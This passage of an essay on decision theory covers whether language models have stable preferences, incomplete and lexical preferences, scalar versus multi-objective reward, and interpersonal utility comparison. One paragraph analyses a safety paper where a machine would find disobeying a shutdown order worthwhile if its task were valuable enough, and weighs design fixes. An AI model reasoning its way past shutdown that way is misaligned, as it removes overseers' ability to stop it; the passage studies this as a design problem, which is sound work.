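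Rankings also don't always carry over to choices that settle an outcome. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where no later moves could affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

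### Three accounts

The simplest account of these results is that a model has values, which a fitted utility measures with some error. This explains why the broad order of outcomes stays the same when the setting changes, and why models steer picks that are supposed to be random. It doesn't easily explain the exchange rates or the lack of an effect on written work. The exchange rates might reflect the models' guesses about what users want, and the lack of an effect might come from their training to be helpful. Both explanations are plausible, but a fitted utility is not much use for predicting behaviour if other factors override it so often.

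Trhlik and colleagues prefer to say that a model has a family of stances, one for each setting. This fits their results well. However, we could always describe such a family as a single utility function that treats "$1 million in a school essay" and "$1 million in a Reddit post" as different outcomes. We would learn little from finding that such a function fits, as with the twitching robot. Their account is informative only if the utilities fitted in one setting predict what the model does in other tasks in the same setting.

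On a third account, the model reproduces judgements it learned in training. Slama and colleagues think this probably explains their own results, and it also accounts for the similarity between models. Models could learn these judgements from developers' training as well as from web text. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured which kinds of question 20 models would rather answer, and found that two models' rankings typically had a correlation of about 0.79. An answer's potential benefit and harm, which developers train models to consider, had large and stable effects on the choices. But nearly every model ranked questions about leisure highest, and it is not obvious that anyone trained them to.

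This last account is compatible with the first if it is only about where the preferences came from. The two accounts conflict and make different predictions if the last also includes the claim that the learned judgements appear when the model is given a question like those in its training, and have little effect otherwise.

| Test | One set of values | A family indexed by setting | Learned judgements |
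|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the model's own view in each setting | The same exchange rates | Different exchange rates | Rates like those people express in such settings |
| Let the model act without asking what it prefers | It follows its one ranking | It follows the ranking for that setting | It follows a ranking only in familiar kinds of case |
| Change the ranking by further training | Behaviour changes everywhere | Behaviour changes mainly in the setting used for training | Answers change more than behaviour |

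The evidence so far is mixed and comes mostly from the middle row. It favours values of some kind when a model can determine the result directly, but learned judgements when the model can only put in more work. To test the top row, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on settings while telling the model to keep its own view separate from the text it is writing.

Invented examples could help to separate values from imitation. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes two fictional currencies, Tanas and Tenits, with equal value. In one version, researchers tell a model that people prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. This doesn't show which currency people like more, since 28 is more than 26. A model that then favoured Tanas would be copying the pattern of the sentence, because it would have no reason to value them more.

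The test in the bottom row is to change the preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, and report that the change carried over to new scenarios. Researchers could next test whether it also carried over to refusals, random picks and failed payments. They could also alter the internal activity that predicts an outcome's utility. If that changed the model's answers but not its actions, the ranking would have little effect on what the model does outside the questionnaire.

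Slama and colleagues suggest varying the amount of helpfulness training. If this training suppresses a model's preferences, copies that receive less of it should work noticeably better for the recipients they prefer. If the preferences are only learned associations, the difference in performance between recipients should stay small however little of this training a copy receives.

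## Can everything one agent values be put on a single scale?

Researchers who accept only "A" or "B" as an answer can fit one utility function to a long list of outcomes, even if the agent has no single scale for comparing them. Similarly, a student who has to choose between law and music may pick one without thinking it is better than the other. If an agent can't rank some of the things it values against each other, its preferences violate completeness, and no single utility function represents them.

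### Units and rankings

Philosophers often call such values incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Someone may think oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but be unable to say how much better, because they have a ranking but no unit for measuring the difference. The student has a bigger problem, because she has no ranking of law and music at all.

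Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a unit for measuring differences in value if the agent's ranking covers gambles. If the breakfast eater also ranks gambles between oatmeal, cereal and toast, and obeys the axioms, we can compare the difference in value between toast and cereal with the difference between cereal and oatmeal. The three breakfasts don't need to share an ingredient. The same method would work for liberty and equality if an agent could rank gambles between them. So an agent can have several basic values and still have a single scale, as long as it can compare every pair of options.

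### A small raise

In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz described someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. We can test whether they are equally good by adding $1,000 a year to the lawyer's salary. Law with the raise is better than law without it, so if law and music were equally good, law with the raise would be better than music. But the raise does not seem to make law better than music. The careers were therefore not equally good, and if neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

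Chang named this the small-improvement argument. We used the same test to find a gap in the grant-allocating machine's preferences. Raz's conclusion is about how good the careers are, so it would still hold even if the student made up her mind.

Some philosophers reply that one career is better and the student doesn't know which. Similarly, someone who can't tell by lifting two suitcases which is heavier still won't be able to tell after a coin is added to one, even though both have a weight. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) reject gaps in value but grant that the careers still seem unranked when we imagine exactly how each life would go. That impression doesn't refute the reply, since someone could know every fact about both lives and still misjudge their value.

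John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, so counting a man's hairs won't always settle whether he is bald. Similarly, there may be nothing to settle whether a career in law is better than one in music, worse or equally good, and a raise of $1,000 may still leave law a borderline case. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument can't be used to distinguish a real gap from this kind of vagueness.

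Broome also argues that vagueness rules out gaps. He imagines a series of legal careers, from dismal to superb, each compared with the same musical career. If there is a gap somewhere in the middle, its edges are presumably blurred. At the upper edge, it is false that music is better, and unsettled whether law is. But under Broome's "collapsing principle", if it is false that music is better but not false that law is, then law is better. That would make the edge sharp. Since the edges plainly are blurred, he concludes that there is no gap, only vagueness. But the principle is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports many counterexamples, and a believer in gaps can reply that the edge is unsettled between "law is better" and "neither is better", with no reason to settle it in favor of law.

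Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor. Chang argues that one small step in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so we can also compare Mozart with Michelangelo. Her reasoning looks worryingly similar to the faulty argument that nobody is bald because losing one hair never makes a man bald.

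On the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two are on a par if we may prefer either. The student could then firmly prefer music and her brother law, without either making a mistake. Each could have complete preferences and a vNM utility, even though the careers themselves are on a par.

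### A set of utilities

Rabinowicz also notes that options which no single number fits might still be represented by lists of numbers. One simple approach is to give each career a range, such as 40 to 60 for law and 45 to 55 for music, and to leave careers unranked if their ranges overlap. But this would leave law with the raise, at 41 to 61, unranked against law without it, even though law with the raise is better. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that intervals are incompatible with parity.

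A set of utility functions works better than a single one. Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming completeness, which he considered perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. One of his theorems was false as stated, but Aumann (1964) showed in a correction that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the ranking, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

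Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences which obey the other standard axioms have a set of utility functions U such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x) for every u in U.

The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. Suppose the student's set contains two functions. One gives a lot of weight to security and the other to creative freedom, and both count a raise as an improvement.

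| Career | u₁ (security) | u₂ (creative freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| A, law | 3 | 1 |
| A+, law with a raise | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| B, music | 1 | 3 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so the student prefers A+ to A. But u₁ ranks both above music and u₂ ranks both below it, so she has no preference between music and either legal career. This is the pattern in Raz's example.

No single function produces this pattern. For example, the average of u₁ and u₂ is 2 for both A and B, and 2.1 for A+. This matches her preference for A+ over A, but it also implies a preference for A+ over B, which she doesn't have. She would prefer law to B if the raise were big enough. If both utilities rise in proportion to the raise, one more than twenty times as large would put law above 3 on u₂ as well, and both functions would then rank law above B.

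Adding the average of two functions in the set doesn't change the preferences it represents, because if both functions rank a pair of lotteries the same way, their average does too. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique apart from changes like this.

The theorem doesn't explain why there is more than one function. If the student is ignorant, one function is correct but she doesn't know which. If "better" is vague, nothing settles which function is correct. If there is a real gap in the ranking, it is a mistake to look for a single correct function.

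### The sealed envelopes

Money pumps don't clearly force an agent to close such gaps in its preferences, because it can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. Choices between gambles make the gaps harder to defend. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare published a puzzle about prizes in opaque boxes, which we can adapt to the student. A fair coin has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains an offer in law and which contains an offer in music. Someone then attaches a $1,000 raise to one envelope.

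| Coin | Envelope with the raise | Other envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Law with a raise | Music |
| Tails | Music with a raise | Law |

It seems obvious that she should take the envelope with the raise, because it gives her the same even chance of each career as the other envelope, plus $1,000. But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between law with a raise and music, and if it landed tails, between music with a raise and law. She has no preference in either case. So she knows that once she saw what was inside the envelopes, she would not prefer the one with the raise.

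An agent with complete preferences would not face this puzzle. If law and music were equally good, the envelope with the raise would be better however the coin landed. If law were much better, that envelope would be better on heads and worse on tails, but the gain would exceed the loss.

Hare thinks she should take the raise. Philosophers including Miriam Schoenfield and Ryan Doody deny that she has to, because whichever way the coin landed, neither envelope is better. Calculating with the set of utilities gives Hare's answer. If the raise takes music from (1, 3) to (1.1, 3.1), the envelope with the raise has an expected utility of 2.1 on both functions, and the other has 2. Someone who believes in gaps can therefore take the raise, but only by rejecting the principle that a gamble can't be better overall unless it is better in some state.

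Tarsney and colleagues designed their argument to work against people who have already rejected that principle. We can state it with two people, Ann and Ben, and one coin.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Different careers | Ann: law. Ben: music. | Ann: music. Ben: law. |
| Same career | Ann: law with a raise. Ben: law. | Ann: music. Ben: music. |

Choosing the same career for both improves Ann's prospect, since her even chance of law now comes with a raise, and leaves Ben's unchanged. The principle of Personal Good implies that a gamble is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. So the same-career gamble is better overall.

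But if the two careers are unranked, an outcome with two lawyers or two musicians is neither better nor worse than one with a lawyer and a musician, and a small raise doesn't change that. So no outcome of the same-career gamble is better than any outcome of the other gamble. Negative Dominance then implies that the same-career gamble can't be better. If we keep both principles, we have to give up the claim that the careers are unranked.

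Negative Dominance is weaker than the principle that caused the problem with the envelopes, because it compares every outcome of one gamble with every outcome of the other, not just those in the same state. For instance, the student can take the raise without violating it, since law with a raise is better than law without one.

A tempting reply is that two lawyers, one of them with a raise, really are better than a lawyer and a musician. Ann is better off, and Ben isn't worse off. But Brian Hedden shows that "better for someone and not worse for anyone" leads in a circle if some options are unranked. We can construct one with the same two careers:

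| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law | Music with a raise |
| 2 | Law with a raise | Law |
| 3 | Music | Law with a raise |
| 4 | Music with a raise | Music |

By this rule, each outcome is better than the one above it, and outcome 1 is better than outcome 4.

The better reply is to reject Negative Dominance. Suppose we can add Ann's and Ben's utilities (whether that makes sense is a separate question). The same-career gamble then gives a total of 6.1 on heads and 2 on tails on u₁, and 2.1 on heads and 6 on tails on u₂. Its average is 4.05 on both functions, so it is better on both than different careers, which give a certain total of 4. Each function also ranks one of the gamble's outcomes above different careers, but that outcome is heads on u₁ and tails on u₂.

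Anyone who represents an agent's preferences by a set of utility functions like the student's must reject Negative Dominance, even for one person. Suppose a third career is worth 1.5 on both functions. An even gamble between law and music is worth 2 on both, so it is better than the third career, although neither law nor music is.

Tarsney and colleagues agree that this is the most natural reply. They suggest a replacement principle, on which one gamble is better than another only if every acceptable way of filling the gaps makes some outcome of the first better than some outcome of the second. The same-career gamble meets this condition. The replacement suits Broome's view especially well, because he thinks some complete ranking always holds, though it is unsettled which one. But it doesn't help Schoenfield and Doody, whose position on the envelopes relies on a principle even stronger than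 Negative Dominance.

The two principles also conflict even when everything can be ranked. Suppose one person has a one-in-three chance of a bad life. If her life is good, two more people exist, with a one-in-three chance that both have bad lives. If their lives are good too, four more people exist on the same terms, and so on. Anyone who exists has a two-in-three chance of a good life. But when the process stops, the people with bad lives always outnumber the rest by one: 1 to 0, then 2 to 1, then 4 to 3. If we swap the good and bad lives, everyone's chances get worse, but good lives always outnumber bad ones. Personal Good implies that the first arrangement is better. If good and bad lives count equally, Negative Dominance implies that it can't be. So at least one of the principles has exceptions, which makes it easier to accept another for unranked careers.

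One could reject Personal Good instead, as some egalitarians do because it ignores how equal the results are. But that objection has little to do with gaps, and the argument still works if we change the example so that the favoured gamble's results are no less equal. I think the argument shows that believing in gaps has a drawback, but not that the drawback is too great to accept, particularly for those who think "better" is vague.

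### Goods that nothing outweighs

Some people rank one good above any amount of another. They think, for example, that no number of cured headaches would be worth a human life. Such a ranking can still fit on a common scale. Suppose that curing n headaches is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ and a life is worth 1,000. However many headaches we cure, their total value stays below 1. These are ordinary utilities that obey continuity. An agent that had them would accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing a life in exchange for curing one headache, because the risk lowers expected utility by 0.1 and the cure raises it by 0.5.

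Continuity fails if the agent refuses every such chance, however small. As with the Safety First goal, we can represent this agent with two numbers, the second of which only breaks ties. The agent prefers (3, 3) to (3, 1), and (3, 1) to (1, 3). A gamble that gives (1, 3) with probability ε > 0 and (3, 3) otherwise has an average first number of 3 − 2ε. This is below 3 however small ε is, so the agent always prefers (3, 1) to the gamble. Continuity requires the agent to prefer the gamble for some ε > 0.

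Such utilities are called lexical because the comparison works like alphabetical order. They are also non-Archimedean, because no multiple of (0, 1) exceeds (1, 0), whereas adding an ordinary positive number to itself enough times eventually exceeds any other number.

A set of ordinary utility functions can't represent this ranking. If a function gave the second number any weight, a large enough gain in it would outweigh a small loss in the first. So every function in the set must ignore the second number, and then none can break ties in the first. In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) obtains a similar result for continuous functions.

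The student's numbers show how the three approaches differ:

| Rule for the two numbers | A (3, 1) and B (1, 3) | A+ (3.1, 1.1) and B (1, 3) | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | Equally good | A+ is better | None |
| Require both to agree | Unranked | Unranked | Completeness |
| Give the first priority | A is better | A+ is better | Continuity |

An agent's refusal to trade doesn't always show which rule it follows. Raz imagines someone who indignantly refuses a large sum to leave his spouse for a month. Raz denies that this person must rank companionship above any amount of money, because then anyone who ever chose money over companionship would be acting against reason. Raz thinks refusing to compare the two is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

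### One reward or several

AI researchers have had a similar dispute about rewards. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that we can understand intelligence as serving the maximisation of reward. By reward they meant a single number, which they wrote can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that agents should have a separate reward for each objective.

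One argument against using weighted sums to combine values is that they can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose a kitchen robot can choose among three meal plans that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for health and enjoyment. A designer may well want the balanced plan. But if health has weight w and enjoyment 1 − w, the unbalanced plans score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. The balanced plan scores 4 whatever the weights are, so the robot never picks it.

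That is a good objection to weighted sums, but not to scoring each plan with a single number. The designer could score each plan by the lower of its two results, which gives 0, 0 and 4. An agent can have several objectives and still have one utility function, provided the function can combine them in ways other than adding.

Vamplew and colleagues' point about lexical priorities is stronger, since no single utility function can represent them over all lotteries. They also give a good practical reason to keep rewards separate during learning, even if a robot's owner can rank every meal. A robot that has learned about health and enjoyment separately can adapt quickly when its owner starts to care more about health, whereas one that has only seen the combined score has to learn again.

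They also point to animals, which have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. But an animal still has to act, and it might combine its drives into one ranking when it does. We would need evidence about its choices to know whether that ranking has gaps.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to the reward hypothesis, their third "dogma", because it assumes completeness. A Markov reward requires the four axioms and a fifth about time, so a designer who writes one down assumes that her goal ranks every pair of outcomes. They doubt that this is always appropriate, and ask how we would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They would keep using rewards while recognising what a designer gives up by doing so.

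*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* goes further and argues that some machines need to represent gaps in a person's preferences to be safe. It considers a robot that learns a person's preferences from her choices and decides whether to act or defer to her. If the robot believes she is rational, it always has reason to defer. But developers usually collect preferences by making people pick one of two answers. If she can't rank the two, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot then takes her to be irrational and has less reason to defer.

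A gap in an agent's preferences produces a different pattern of choices from ordinary noise. Suppose a student always picks law with a raise over law, and music with a raise over music, but splits evenly between law and music whichever has the raise. The Thurstonian model that researchers use on language models can't fit these answers. Under that model, her consistency about raises means that her utilities barely vary, and the even split means that law and music are worth about the same to her. A raise for either one should then decide her choice, but she still splits evenly.

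The paper argues for lexical utilities by considering shutdown. If disobeying an order to shut down lowers a machine's utility by a fixed amount, a sufficiently valuable task will make disobedience worthwhile. Giving obedience lexical priority removes that incentive, however valuable the task. But as with Safety First, the machine may then largely neglect its work. A designer could instead cap the value of tasks well below the penalty for disobedience. The machine would then take some small risks of disobeying, which may or may not be acceptable.

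Whether machines need to represent gaps in a person's preferences depends partly on which explanation of the small-improvement argument is right. If the student doesn't know which career would be better for her, a machine can treat her as having one unknown utility function and help her learn about it. If there is no ranking to discover, asking her again will only produce another arbitrary pick, and the machine would be wrong to infer a preference from it.

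## Can the values of different agents be measured on a common scale?

Adding Ann's utility to Ben's assumes that a unit means the same for both of them, and nothing in the axioms supports that. Suppose they are choosing a holiday together. Ann's utilities for holidays X and Y are 1 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 0.6, so X has the higher total, 1 to 0.6. Doubling Ben's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged, because vNM utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, but it gives Y the higher total, 1.2 to 1.

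Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that a person's immediate sense of preference gives no basis for comparing different people's utilities, and their method uses gambles to set a separate unit for each person. They also rejected the slogan "the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number", because nobody can maximise two functions at once. Their theory of coalitions assumes that players can transfer utility to each other like money, but this doesn't make their utilities comparable, since a dollar can pass from a rich player to a poor one without being worth the same to both. Richard Jeffrey observed in *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) that we can't discuss whether utilities are comparable within their theory of personal preference, because nothing in that theory depends on the answer.

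Yet people make such comparisons all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of having a ticket to a Mozart concert that he can't attend and wanting to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. He has to compare differences (how much each friend would gain) rather than levels (how happy each would end up), since the friend who would end up happiest may have been happy anyway.

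To add up utilities, we need to compare only differences. If we add 5 to all of Ben's numbers, both totals rise by 5 and the same holiday wins. A rule that favours whoever is worst off, such as John Rawls's, requires us to compare levels. Harsanyi shows that on an interval scale, comparing people's levels also tells us how their differences compare. Suppose Ann at 0 is as well off as Ben at 10, and Ann at 1 is as well off as Ben at 14. One of Ann's units is then worth four of Ben's. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit in the same way, by matching the freezing and boiling points of water. We can put both thermometers in the same water, but it is much less clear what Ann and Ben have in common that we could match.

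### Robbins and the Brahmin

In the 1920s, economists such as A. C. Pigou argued for taxing the rich to help the poor on the grounds that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, denied that economics could establish this. We can observe that a person prefers one thing to another, but Robbins thought no test could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

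Robbins explained his position in a 1938 comment, where he recalled a story about an official in India who tried to explain utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he couldn't see how to prove him wrong. Mises Wire quotes his explanation that we can verify claims about one person's utility by introspection or observation, but claims that compare two people are different because nobody can introspect someone else's mind.

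He called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism" and found most political calculations that didn't treat people as if they were equal "morally revolting". He argued that economists assume this equality rather than find it in the evidence, but he did not conclude that governments should ignore the poor.

Robbins's standard of proof is very strict. If one patient has a severed artery and another has a paper cut, a doctor infers from their wounds, their behaviour and the similarity of their nervous systems that the first is suffering more. She relies on much the same evidence to infer that they have minds at all. Harsanyi similarly says that our comparisons may often be mistaken without being meaningless. Robbins is more convincing about exact amounts. Nobody knows what observation would show that Ben's gain from a holiday is 0.6 times Ann's rather than 1.2 times, and the choice between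 X and Y depends on which it is.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to get from preferences to sums of utility without any such observation. It has three assumptions. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the four axioms. A ranking of the same lotteries on behalf of society also obeys them. And this social ranking respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if someone prefers the first while nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first. The theorem is that the social ranking then has a utility function of the form

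W(L) = a₁U₁(L) + a₂U₂(L) + … + aₙUₙ(L),

where Uᵢ(L) is person i's expected utility from lottery L and every weight aᵢ is positive.

The proof is short for two people. Let Z be an option with a utility of 0 for both Ann and Ben. Option P gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and option Q gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. Call society's utilities for Z, P and Q 0, a and b. Now take another option, worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben. A lottery with a 30% chance of P, a 50% chance of Q and a 20% chance of Z has the same expected utilities for them. Both are indifferent between the lottery and the new option, so society must be too. The lottery is worth 0.3a + 0.5b to society, so the new option is worth 0.3a + 0.5b as well. The same reasoning gives a weighted sum for every other option. (If its utilities are too large or negative, we first mix it with enough of the others to get expected utilities that such a lottery can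 match.)

We read the weights a and b off a social ranking that we already had, so the theorem doesn't derive utilitarianism from rationality and unanimity alone. One planner might add Ann's and Ben's utilities as they stand and choose holiday X, while another counts Ben's twice and chooses Y. Both rankings obey the axioms and respect unanimity. The theorem shows that each must be a weighted sum, but it gives no reason to adopt one over the other. Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because they are fair only if the units already match. If we halve Ben's numbers, we have to double his weight to keep the same ranking.

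The assumption that society should obey independence is also open to doubt. The economist Peter Diamond raised a problem for it in 1967. To illustrate the problem, suppose Ann and Ben equally need a single kidney. If giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, then independence implies that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as giving it to Ann outright. Many people think the coin is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. A defender can reply that "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney". Broome gives the same kind of reply to apparent violations of transitivity, and it has the same drawback here.

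### A sum of what?

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s, and John Weymark argued in more detail in 1991, that even if we knew the right weights, the weighted total of people's utilities need not be a total of their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. A person's vNM utility and welfare might be different functions of the same outcomes, as u and v = u² are. For example, utility might be the square root of welfare for both Ann and Ben.

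| | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total vNM utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal policy | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Equal policy | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal policy, although the unequal one has more total welfare. A society that ranked policies by this sum would not be utilitarian, since it would give up some welfare to spread the rest more evenly. On this view, the theorem describes the form a social ranking must take but doesn't show that society should maximise welfare.

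Harsanyi reports a related objection from Kenneth Arrow and Rawls that vNM utilities express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. He answers that the axioms exclude the thrill of gambling, because only the final probabilities count. What someone would risk for an outcome therefore shows how much it matters to her. If Ann prefers an even chance of a new house or her old job to an even chance of her old house or a new job, the new house is a bigger improvement for her than the new job.

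Harsanyi's reply deals with the thrill of gambling but not with caution about welfare itself. Ann may get no excitement from gambles and still refuse to risk a decent life for an even chance of a wonderful one. The reply succeeds if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, so that utilities under risk measure amounts of good. Arrow could not have used it to defend a sum of welfare because, as Quiggin notes, he described cardinal utility under certainty as "a meaningless concept". If Arrow was right, the sum cannot misstate amounts of welfare, since there are no such amounts to add.

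### Equal ranges and equal variance

The simplest way to fix the units is to give every person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that this is the only way to compare people if utility is just a measure of how strongly they prefer things. Sen had objected in 1970 that other rules are equally symmetrical, such as setting each person's worst option at 0 and scaling the rest so that each person's utilities add up to 1.

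In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) think some rules for putting values on a common scale are better than others. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but comparing the values of different agents poses the same mathematical problem. They judge a rule by whether it gives each party an "equal say" in the decision.

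Sen's alternative, which scales each person's utilities to add up to 1, fails the test. Suppose Ann dreads one of four options and is indifferent among the others, with utilities (0, 1, 1, 1), while Ben longs for one option and is indifferent among the others, with utilities (1, 0, 0, 0). Their preferences are mirror images, so they should have the same influence. But scaling changes Ann's utilities to (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and leaves Ben's unchanged, so Ben's one strong preference counts three times as much as Ann's.

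Equal ranges treats Ann and Ben alike, but it ignores everything between the best and the worst. In the paper's example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Under equal ranges, lying is as wrong on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so Sophie shouldn't lie, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%. The same problem arises between people. If someone who sorts everything into acceptable and unacceptable disagrees about paint with someone who also has views about paradise and torture, the first person's preference gets far more weight, because her full range is at stake and almost none of the other person's is.

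Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to give every party's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the utilities from their mean. To do this, we divide each party's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. One of their arguments is that a party who is indifferent between all the options has no influence, so we can measure a party's influence by how far its utilities are from indifference. If a party values two options at 3 and 4, the nearest point of indifference is 3.5 and 3.5. The straight-line distance from indifference is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. But if we measured distance by the largest change to any one utility, the same argument would lead to equal ranges.

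They also argue from voting theory that a small increase in any party's weight should improve the expected result by the same amount, measured by that party's rescaled utilities. Only rescaling all parties' utilities to equal variance meets this condition. Someone who cared about the chance of getting their way, but not about how much was at stake, would choose a different rule.

The two leading rules can pick different options. Suppose Ann and Ben have four options, and their utilities already run from 0 to 1.

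| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | 1.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal variance | 2.35 | 2.12 | 0 | 2 |

Equalising the ranges leaves the utilities unchanged and favours option 2. To equalise the variances, we divide Ann's utilities by 0.426 and Ben's by 0.5. Ann's utilities are less spread out because she cares about little except option 1, so they are scaled up more than Ben's, and option 1 wins.

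The result with equal variance also depends on how we list the options. Suppose option 1 is a week by the sea, and we list it twice because two airlines fly there, although neither Ann nor Ben cares which they use. The list now has five entries, two of them worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben. Listing the seaside twice changes the standard deviations to 0.482 for Ann and 0.490 for Ben, so the seaside's total becomes 2.07 and it loses to option 2, which totals 2.14.

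Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by fixing the scale across all the decisions a person might face, weighting each by how likely it was before the person learned anything. They also prove that applying any rule of this kind to one decision at a time can lead to cyclic choices, which is another reason to fix the scale across decisions. But someone has to supply those probabilities, and Ann and Ben need to use the same ones.

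People can also gain by lying about their utilities. If Ann reports that option 2 is worth 0 to her, the equal ranges rule produces a three-way tie between options 1, 2 and 4. Breaking the tie by drawing lots gives her an expected utility of 0.35, compared with 0.05 if she had been honest. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the research, notes that no rule of this kind is immune to lying unless it lets one party dictate the result. The post also says that the search for a principled rule has failed "in a certain sense".

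Whether that failure matters depends on what the rule is for. It is hard to believe that everyone's utilities actually span equal ranges. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* asks why we should assume that intervals of utility are the same for everyone when people differ so much in how long a minute seems to them. But a rule can also be a fair way to settle disputes. If one person had vastly stronger preferences than anybody else, the others might accept that and still agree to scale her utilities down so that she didn't decide everything.

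### Imagining being someone else

To find out who would enjoy the concert, Harsanyi doesn't equalise anyone's range. He imagines being each friend. It isn't enough to imagine himself in their seats, because a friend who loves Mozart and a friend who can't stand him would be sitting in the same place. He has to imagine having their tastes too. Harsanyi writes this as

Uᵢ(A) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the position person i would be in, and Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that person has from their genes, education and experience. The function V stands for the laws of psychology. It is the same for everyone, because Rᵢ already includes all the differences between people, so its values are on one scale.

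Harsanyi also used this idea to choose between societies. Heath (1988) describes the choice as one between lottery tickets, where each ticket gives you a life in a particular society but you don't know whose. One society has a high income but tolerates slavery. The other has a lower income and equality before the law. Suppose one person in ten is a slave in the first society, a free life there is worth 10, and any life in the second is worth 8. If a slave's life is worth 0, the first society has an average of 9 and is the better choice. If it is worth −20, the average is 7 and the second society is better. The lottery makes the chooser impartial, but she still needs V to compare a slave's life with a free one.

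In a 1993 paper, Broome argued that V need not be the same for everyone if it represents preferences. For example, a monk would rather be a monk with a monk's tastes than a stockbroker with a stockbroker's tastes, and a stockbroker would prefer the reverse. The monk would presumably agree with the stockbroker if he had grown up as the stockbroker did. That explains their disagreement, but they still rank the two lives differently. Harsanyi could say that V measures the satisfaction in each life, not what anyone prefers. Then there may well be one correct V, but the common scale would come from a fact about satisfaction and not from the preferences the theorem started with.

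Harsanyi accepts that we have only rough personal estimates of V and that these estimates are worst for people whose backgrounds differ greatly from ours. For example, he imagines a group who claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric kind of abstract art. If the art does not move him despite his best efforts, he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few important decisions depend on cases like this.

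### Comparisons that come out of a bargain

Ann and Ben could also negotiate instead of comparing their utilities first. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) argues that bargaining itself produces comparisons, because the parties must decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. He looks for units of utility that make the same outcome both efficient (the highest total) and equitable (gains shared evenly).

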